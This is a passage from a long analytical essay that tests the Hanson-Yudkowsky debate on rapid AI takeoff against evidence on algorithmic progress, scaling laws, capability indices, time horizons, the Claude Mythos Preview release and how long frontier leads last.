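Language models are a better test because they work on many subjects. Most of them use one general design, the transformer, which repeats similar layers many times and has no separate part for law or chemistry. Researchers also use it for images and speech. This design is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a general architecture than to Hanson's of a mind as complicated as a city.

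Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued such systems would be. According to the review, he predicted in the debate that human-level AI would work across many subjects, but did not clearly predict that its architecture would be simple.

Developers train language models on a large share of everything humans have written, and choosing that text takes skill. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section. This reliance on human writing supports Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters. But a model absorbs centuries of that knowledge in months of training, so the need for content is less of an obstacle to rapid progress than Hanson suggested.

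The evidence on computing power counts most clearly against Yudkowsky, who guessed that a 2008 desktop computer would be enough. The review dates the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used for large training runs doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold in eight years.

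Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky later argued that AI's computing bills were huge because researchers weren't capable enough to find more efficient methods. He may be right, but the size of today's training runs doesn't show whether better researchers would have needed less compute.

In 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described a simple, general system that would learn from human writing using enormous computing power. Hanson emphasized content but hoped people could write it down for the machine, while Yudkowsky emphasized general architecture but expected it to need little hardware.

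Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that 70 years of AI research showed that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform others. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first but later held back progress, and the breakthroughs came from search and learning on faster computers. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own understanding of a subject to succeed.

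This counts against both Cyc and designing an AI from a theory of how minds think. Sutton argued that the contents of minds are far too complex for researchers to build in, so they should instead build methods that can discover such things. His lesson is compatible with Hanson's emphasis on content if machines do the learning, and with Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight if the important insights are ways of using more computing power. Researchers have since tried to measure how much progress came from bigger computers and how much from better methods, which Sutton's lesson doesn't establish.

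### Estimates of algorithmic progress

In 2013, Katja Grace compared how much better algorithms and better hardware had contributed to several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulations. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small steps. She warned that these areas were probably more favorable than most.

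The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Meanwhile, the computing power used in training runs grew roughly ten-million-fold over about a decade.

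In estimates like this, algorithmic progress means any improvement in AI performance that increased computing power doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain. Gains from unmeasured inputs, such as better training data, therefore also count as algorithmic progress.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes a problem with his own paper, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computing power also had the best methods, the calculation could attribute gains to the wrong cause, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Published estimates, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance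 that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

If methods became ten times more efficient every year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two models have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see how the differences could add up to that much.

### Why the largest gains depended on scale

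In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient than the baseline, an older type of network called an LSTM. The combined gain was smaller evidently because some of the improvements overlapped.

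Then they trained models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The gains from other improvements to transformers since 2017 showed little sign of growing with scale.

The other change that depended strongly on scale was in how to spend a larger computing budget. An influential 2020 paper had recommended spending it mostly on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper recommended increasing model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The two methods work about equally well for small models, but the older one wastes more and more computing power as models grow.

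Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the scale of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so each tenfold gain counts equally. On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress. The total gain is still about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure. Better data and many small improvements might explain the difference.

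The extrapolation is very long. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), while leading models have many billions. Few people have looked for the best way to train large LSTMs, so a better method might shrink the gap. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 352-fold estimate.

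If the result is roughly right, it complicates the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Most of the measured progress came from very few ideas, as Yudkowsky would expect. But those ideas would have been much less useful to a project in a basement with little compute. For training runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, tiny by current standards, algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of Moore's law at 32-fold, so at that scale hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

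The gains from a single idea can also look like the result of years of steady research. Suppose a new design initially cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of five, and that factor doubles each time a laboratory uses ten times as much computing power. After four such increases, the factor is 80. Someone tracking efficiency would see smooth progress, even though nobody had discovered anything since the first year. A takeoff that depends on few insights therefore need not be sudden if developers need years to buy the chips required to get the full benefit.

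Algorithmic progress also becomes hard to summarize as one rate, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use a transformer with the same further improvement. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure may be extrapolating the growth of computing budgets without realizing it.

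This dependence on scale is the training bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Because of it, estimates of r are too high if they credit all past algorithmic progress to research. Laboratories might also overlook a good idea because it looks ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Studying this evidence made Ho think an explosion is less likely, but he doesn't think the bottleneck rules one out. Future ideas may also work better at small scale than the transformer did, as Byrnes's scenario requires.

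### Computing power and data

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured the contribution of computing power more directly. It compared the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accounting for each model's training compute, release date and developer. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% right to about 69%.

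Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the best model in the paper's first period, which ended in September 2023, and the best in its last, which ended in March 2025. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a further 7.5-fold increase in compute. The paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Methods mattered more for small models, and among the main developers the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

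The result favors Sutton's answer, but it depends on treating computing power and methods as separate. A laboratory can use 5,000 times as much computing power only if its methods still work at that scale. The data also end in March 2025, so they provide little evidence about more recent training by trial and error, which accounts for many of the latest gains.

Better data may explain much of what other studies call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, changing from the 2019 to the 2025 text saved a factor of 12, while changing the recipe saved a factor of 3.7.

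Hanson could cite this as evidence that content matters, but most of the newer collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. Researchers building the 2025 collection, for example, trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. The gain came from better selection of text people had already written, and that selection depended partly on software.

Patel and Han's models were small, so their result may not hold for the largest ones. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think newer recipes helped mainly by keeping large training runs stable, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure.

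Another source of apparent efficiency is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. It also argues that this fall should not be treated as confirmation of the estimates for training, even though both are about threefold a year.

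If data drove much of the progress, automated researchers might speed it up by testing many ways of selecting text, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Patel and Han. But filtering can't bring large gains indefinitely, because the supply of human writing is limited. Laboratories already supplement it with model-generated text, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a harder case, in which AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job and collecting them would take years or decades. Its author expects such shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but doubts they would stop it from accelerating.

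## Smooth curves and sudden jumps in capability

Language models improve smoothly at predicting text, and researchers can forecast this improvement years ahead if they know how much computing power a laboratory will use. Forecasting what the models will be able to do is much harder, because some abilities seem to appear all at once.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of 0.

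Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when models, training text and computing power grow. The Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), fitted this version:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

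Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times as much compute, a laboratory could make both numbers about 3.2 times larger, and the loss would fall by less than 4%, to 1.86. The probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss only to 1.81.

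OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the law doesn't predict what a model with a given loss can do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the few tokens that show whether a model can multiply hardly affect it. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability therefore applies to this law, the best-established curve in the field. The law also doesn't predict when someone will pay for ten times as much compute, or what later training by trial and error will add.

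### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and making them several times larger hardly helped, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

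Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that harsh scoring creates many of these jumps. If a test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, a model that gets most digits right looks as bad as one that guesses. The effect is strongest on long tasks. If a model has to get every step right and its errors are independent, its success rate is its accuracy per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

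| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Task length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 74% | 69 steps |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while success on the whole task rises about 600-fold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic according to how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump became a fairly smooth improvement. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They could also produce "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

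Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and that loss on some of their tasks improved before accuracy did. But they didn't think scoring fully explained the jumps, since some occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick the right option.

Later research supports a middle position. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain threshold. This held even when the score gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for the jumps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* why multiple-choice results are hard to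 forecast. A model's choice depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one. Rescoring an old test can therefore remove a jump without making later jumps easier to forecast.

A jump produced by all-or-nothing scoring can also be a real jump in usefulness when the customer needs the whole task done. Suppose an AI has to take 30 steps to book a business trip. At 80% accuracy per step, it books about one trip in 800 correctly, and no company would pay for that. At 99%, it books about three in four correctly, and the company may need only one employee to deal with the failures.

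The same model is useful much earlier if someone checks every step. A programmer can accept four suggestions out of five and rewrite the fifth. AI can therefore become gradually more helpful to supervised researchers but still become able to work alone quite suddenly. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will see useful weaker systems first, but also gives Yudkowsky a reason to expect abrupt effects from smooth progress.

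### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for an acceleration in the scores of the 17 models that set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. Two connected straight lines fit those scores best if they meet on April 8, 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterward.

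Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the speedup runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its range for the size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The most obvious cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, slightly after the date range ends.

The mismatch may come from the method, which required the two lines to meet. They could therefore show a sudden jump in level only as a bend, possibly one that began too early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to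 three times as fast.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, index scores rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The two trend lines are about 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. The index therefore shows a modest jump in scores as well as a faster rate of progress, but neither is close to a discontinuity equal to many years of progress.

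The older slope depends partly on where the line begins. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until February 2024, when one did by only 0.3 points. A line that starts at GPT-4 therefore includes the lull after a large advance but not the advance. Epoch AI's earlier analysis went back further and found a slope of 8.3 points a year.

Since then, record scores have stayed close to the line for reasoning models, at least until late 2026:

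| Model | Date | ECI score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 |

Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, so the last two rows compare new scores with an extrapolation. The record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) is about five months ahead of the extrapolation and right at the upper end of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. A single result like this could reflect the start of a faster trend or one unusually good model. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating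 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index's name suggests. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and laboratories can train models by trial and error. The fourth is based on a test called WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions laboratories have been training for. This measure showed no acceleration, but the data included only about a year of models from before the change, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

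The essay *General capability* makes a more basic objection, that benchmarks depend on the models they are meant to measure. People write tests that current models can partly do, and developers then try to improve the scores. The essay mentions the 2024 acceleration in this context. A steeper line could partly reflect a closer match between what laboratories train for and what the tests contain.

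### Time horizons and the end of the ruler

METR's time horizon shows a similar change. In Epoch AI's tabulated figures, the 50% horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, doubling about every eight and a half months. It then rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. Comparing pairs of models is a crude way to measure a trend, but Epoch AI's statistical fit also shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

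The two measures agree fairly well. According to Naam, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely heavily on programming.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95% range for the time horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The nonprofit Globaia charts a horizon of roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and notes that METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If a model suddenly became able to do month-long projects, METR's tasks could show that it had passed their upper limit but not by how much.

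The table of steps above suggests why horizons grow exponentially. Halving the error rate per step from 2% to 1% doubles the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, from about 34 steps to 69. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon keeps doubling.

But real models don't have a constant risk of error. If they did, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon. Todd gives 14 hours at 50% and only one hour at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. The model evidently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

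Todd reports that many people expect the horizon to start growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied that this doesn't hold for people, since a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code.

A longer horizon on METR's tasks may not mean equally rapid progress at work. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's series therefore supports a change in slope on well-defined programming tasks, but it can't show whether a further jump happened in 2026.

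### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on two other tests rose from near zero to most or nearly all of the available points within months. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

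The September figure of 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is the score the foundation considers comparable with those of other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing long sessions, so the difference between the two scores is not progress over time.

The increase looks less sudden on the S-shaped curve behind ECI. On that curve, the rise from 0.5% to 30.2% represents about 4.5 units of progress and took four months, and the rise from 30.2% to 62.7% represents about 1.4 units and took six weeks. Both work out to about one unit a month. When scores on a test start near zero, several rounds of improvement can barely change them, and the next few can then raise them sharply.

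General ability probably doesn't explain all of it. Opus 5 scores 6.6 ECI points more than Opus 4.6, and Astra about 5.4 more than Opus 5. If one curve connected ECI to ARC-AGI-3 scores, Opus 5 should have scored closer to 10% than 30%. Its developers may have made particular progress on tasks like these, perhaps because the new test drew attention to them, but three models are too few to tell.

Astra's results on other tests were less dramatic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took 75.

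FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because in June Epoch AI had corrected errors in many of the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

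Steady progress could produce this rise too. The best ECI score went from about 147.5 to 167 over the same period. On a benchmark where each ECI point moves a model 0.34 units along the S-shaped curve, that increase would raise a model's score from 5% to 97.6%. The FrontierMath scores alone are therefore no evidence of a jump, though this doesn't prove that progress was steady, since advanced mathematics also influences ECI. Now that models have solved every problem, the test can't show an acceleration or a slowdown.

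### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model to find weaknesses in important software.

Todd says that on Anthropic's own version of ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. An outside estimate put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, little more than a month ahead of the trend. Todd thought Anthropic's index might include more programming and autonomous tasks, but a reader pointed out that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's data.

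Much of the difference comes from which model Mythos is compared with. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, so a score of 161 would be a gain of six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, so Mythos gained only about 2.5 points in a month over the best model from any company. Anthropic's own gain was larger because it had been slightly behind. Even 161 may be too high, because Anthropic had reportedly tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

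A single model is also weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.9 times faster if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times faster if it began with Opus 4.6.

Mythos was probably an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd takes as a hint that it was about five times larger. Price is a weak guide to size, since a company can charge more for a better product. But an increase in training compute could easily explain the gain. Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, so five times as much compute would add about ten points. That probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because laboratories usually improve their methods and data at the same time.

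Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, though he considered the renewed ability to make models larger a break in itself. If he is right, the jump in capability could happen again only if Anthropic kept increasing the size of its models as quickly.

Later public models returned to the trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos and calculated that the new model was only 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. This fits the explanation that Mythos jumped ahead because of its size, since Opus 4.7 came from Anthropic's cheaper line of models. A week later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, matching the estimate for Mythos. The best score on the public index rose by less than one more point by the end of August.

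METR's results were more ambiguous. Todd had calculated that if Anthropic's index was right, Mythos should have an 80% horizon of about six hours, and he called this a key test. Naam reports that METR found a horizon of three hours, which is still three times as long as Opus 4.6's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a threefold increase takes a little over six months.

The evidence for a jump is strongest in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a weakness that someone has already found.

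Some early comparisons missed this difference. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* considered the two models tied on the UK AI Security Institute's tests. But the institute had tested an earlier version of Mythos, and both models were close to the maximum score on several other benchmarks. When the institute tested the version Anthropic had given to Glasswing participants, Mythos completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

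A cyberattack also has an all-or-nothing result, since a program that exploits a weakness either gives the attacker control or doesn't. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely write a program that let them run arbitrary code on the target machine, while Mythos often could. A fairly small improvement in each step could have produced that difference, but the difference would still matter a great deal to the machine's owner.

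Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in discovering software vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if that much money had been spent on them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

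Public models after Mythos give little reason to think that progress in general ability had permanently sped up by the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the public models can validly be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He argues that this reading fails when it includes the unreleased models Anthropic uses internally.

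## One project far ahead, or many close together

Progress can be smooth across the industry and still leave one company far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single project would get far ahead of the rest, and this is the easiest part of their debate to check.

Yudkowsky thought a small group was more likely than a large industry to build general AI. In a live debate in 2011, he imagined a programming team much like those hoping to build it at the time. The team would combine published ideas with a few deep insights of its own, work in a basement for a while, and build an AI that could reprogram itself. Asked about secret government projects, he said he wasn't very afraid of them. He thought the problem needed bright researchers with good methods and the freedom to ignore progress reports, and that "warm bodies" or "warm computers" wouldn't solve it.

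He also expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them. In an example that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it, so neither can pass its thoughts directly to the other. He compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with a confusing variety of designs, as cars did when some ran on steam. Builders then settle on standards, which let them use one another's improvements. He also pointed to Silicon Valley, where software firms accept that departing employees will take secrets with them, because new employees bring secrets from elsewhere. He compared the idea of a lone project outcompeting the world to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology with a handful of followers.

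The success of large companies and their shared use of the transformer both favor Hanson. The range of subjects a single language model can handle favors Yudkowsky, who took Hanson to expect a population of specialized AIs. Yudkowsky could also say that his prediction concerns an AI able to improve itself without people, which nobody has built yet.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI tracked which public model had the highest ECI score over time. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

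OpenAI thus failed to extend its lead of almost a year. This is only weak evidence against foom, because GPT-4 could do very little of the research that led to its successors.

The leading company also changes less often than the leading model. o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. From June to November 2025, OpenAI led with three successive models, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them.

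Some changes of leader depend on differences too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, but its uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. In its data from around the end of May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, enough to have led for two weeks that winter. In the data from about a month later, it scored 155.1 and no longer counted as having led.

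It is more informative to ask how long a company took to match a score that someone else had already reached. Epoch AI's scores from mid-2026 give these delays:

| Model | Company | Release | ECI score | Time since another model first scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
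| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | April 2026 | 148.9 | at least 8 months |

Measurement error could easily change these delays by a month or more, but none is close to several years. Meta's result is especially notable because its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025 and the company started again with a new laboratory.

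### How methods spread

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier record holders and found that open models were four months behind on average. Its previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month lag.

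Epoch AI's method is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up once the older record holder is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. That fits the average gap of 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true lag may be longer still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones.

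Even a seven-month lag is hard to reconcile with the idea that improvements stay with the company that made them. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Less than half a year later, in May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 142.2, with weights anyone could download.

Published papers, such as those on the transformer and Chinchilla, explain part of this. Researchers also change employers, as Hanson expected. Distillation works between rivals too, and it avoids the problem with the apple because one model can be trained on another's output without sharing its internal concepts. Rivals can distill the leader's best model only as long as the leader lets outsiders use it.

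Hanson had also expected AI projects to trade with one another. Yudkowsky objected in 2011 that firms either publish their research or keep it secret, and that he knew of no group of leading firms that traded innovations only with each other. Language models seem to have spread more through copying and leaks than through trade in parts of minds.

### The price of a place at the front

A project that copies a rival's method still needs the computing power to use it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, a figure it labels speculative.

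Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. GPT-4 would cost about $29 million to train and Grok 4 about $700 million. A small team with one such chip would need 40,000 years to train Grok 4. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to these costs, so few organizations can afford to compete for the lead.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a lead, however. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. Followers can also use less compute. Eight months after GPT-5 came out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched its score with about a seventh as much. On the assumptions above, that compute would cost about $13 million. Many companies could afford that, though they would also need the expertise.

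High costs therefore do more to keep the leaders ahead than to stop others from later reaching the same level of ability. A handful of companies lead the industry, which is more than in Yudkowsky's scenario but a much smaller group than the whole world economy, which Hanson expected to speed up together.

### Models the public can't use

These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released publicly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored 5 points higher than Anthropic's best public model, a lead of about four months at the current pace. But by the outside estimate, Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview was already about as capable, so the gap was largely a difference in what the two companies had released. Anthropic's first public model with a similar score, Claude Fable 5, came two months after the Mythos announcement.

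METR's investigation of Anthropic found more models of this kind. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, so they matter for judging the pace of progress.

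Companies can also get more out of a model than their customers can. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, because METR examined only one company and the others probably have unreleased models too. If every company kept its models private for three months, the gaps between public models would match the gaps between internal ones. If the leader kept its models private for longer than the others did, it could pull further ahead without any change in the public rankings.

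Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed details from METR's report partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He evidently thinks Anthropic knows something its competitors don't, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation of secrecy. But he also thinks they could use the information if they had it, which fits Hanson's view that improvements can spread.

### What a four-month lead could become

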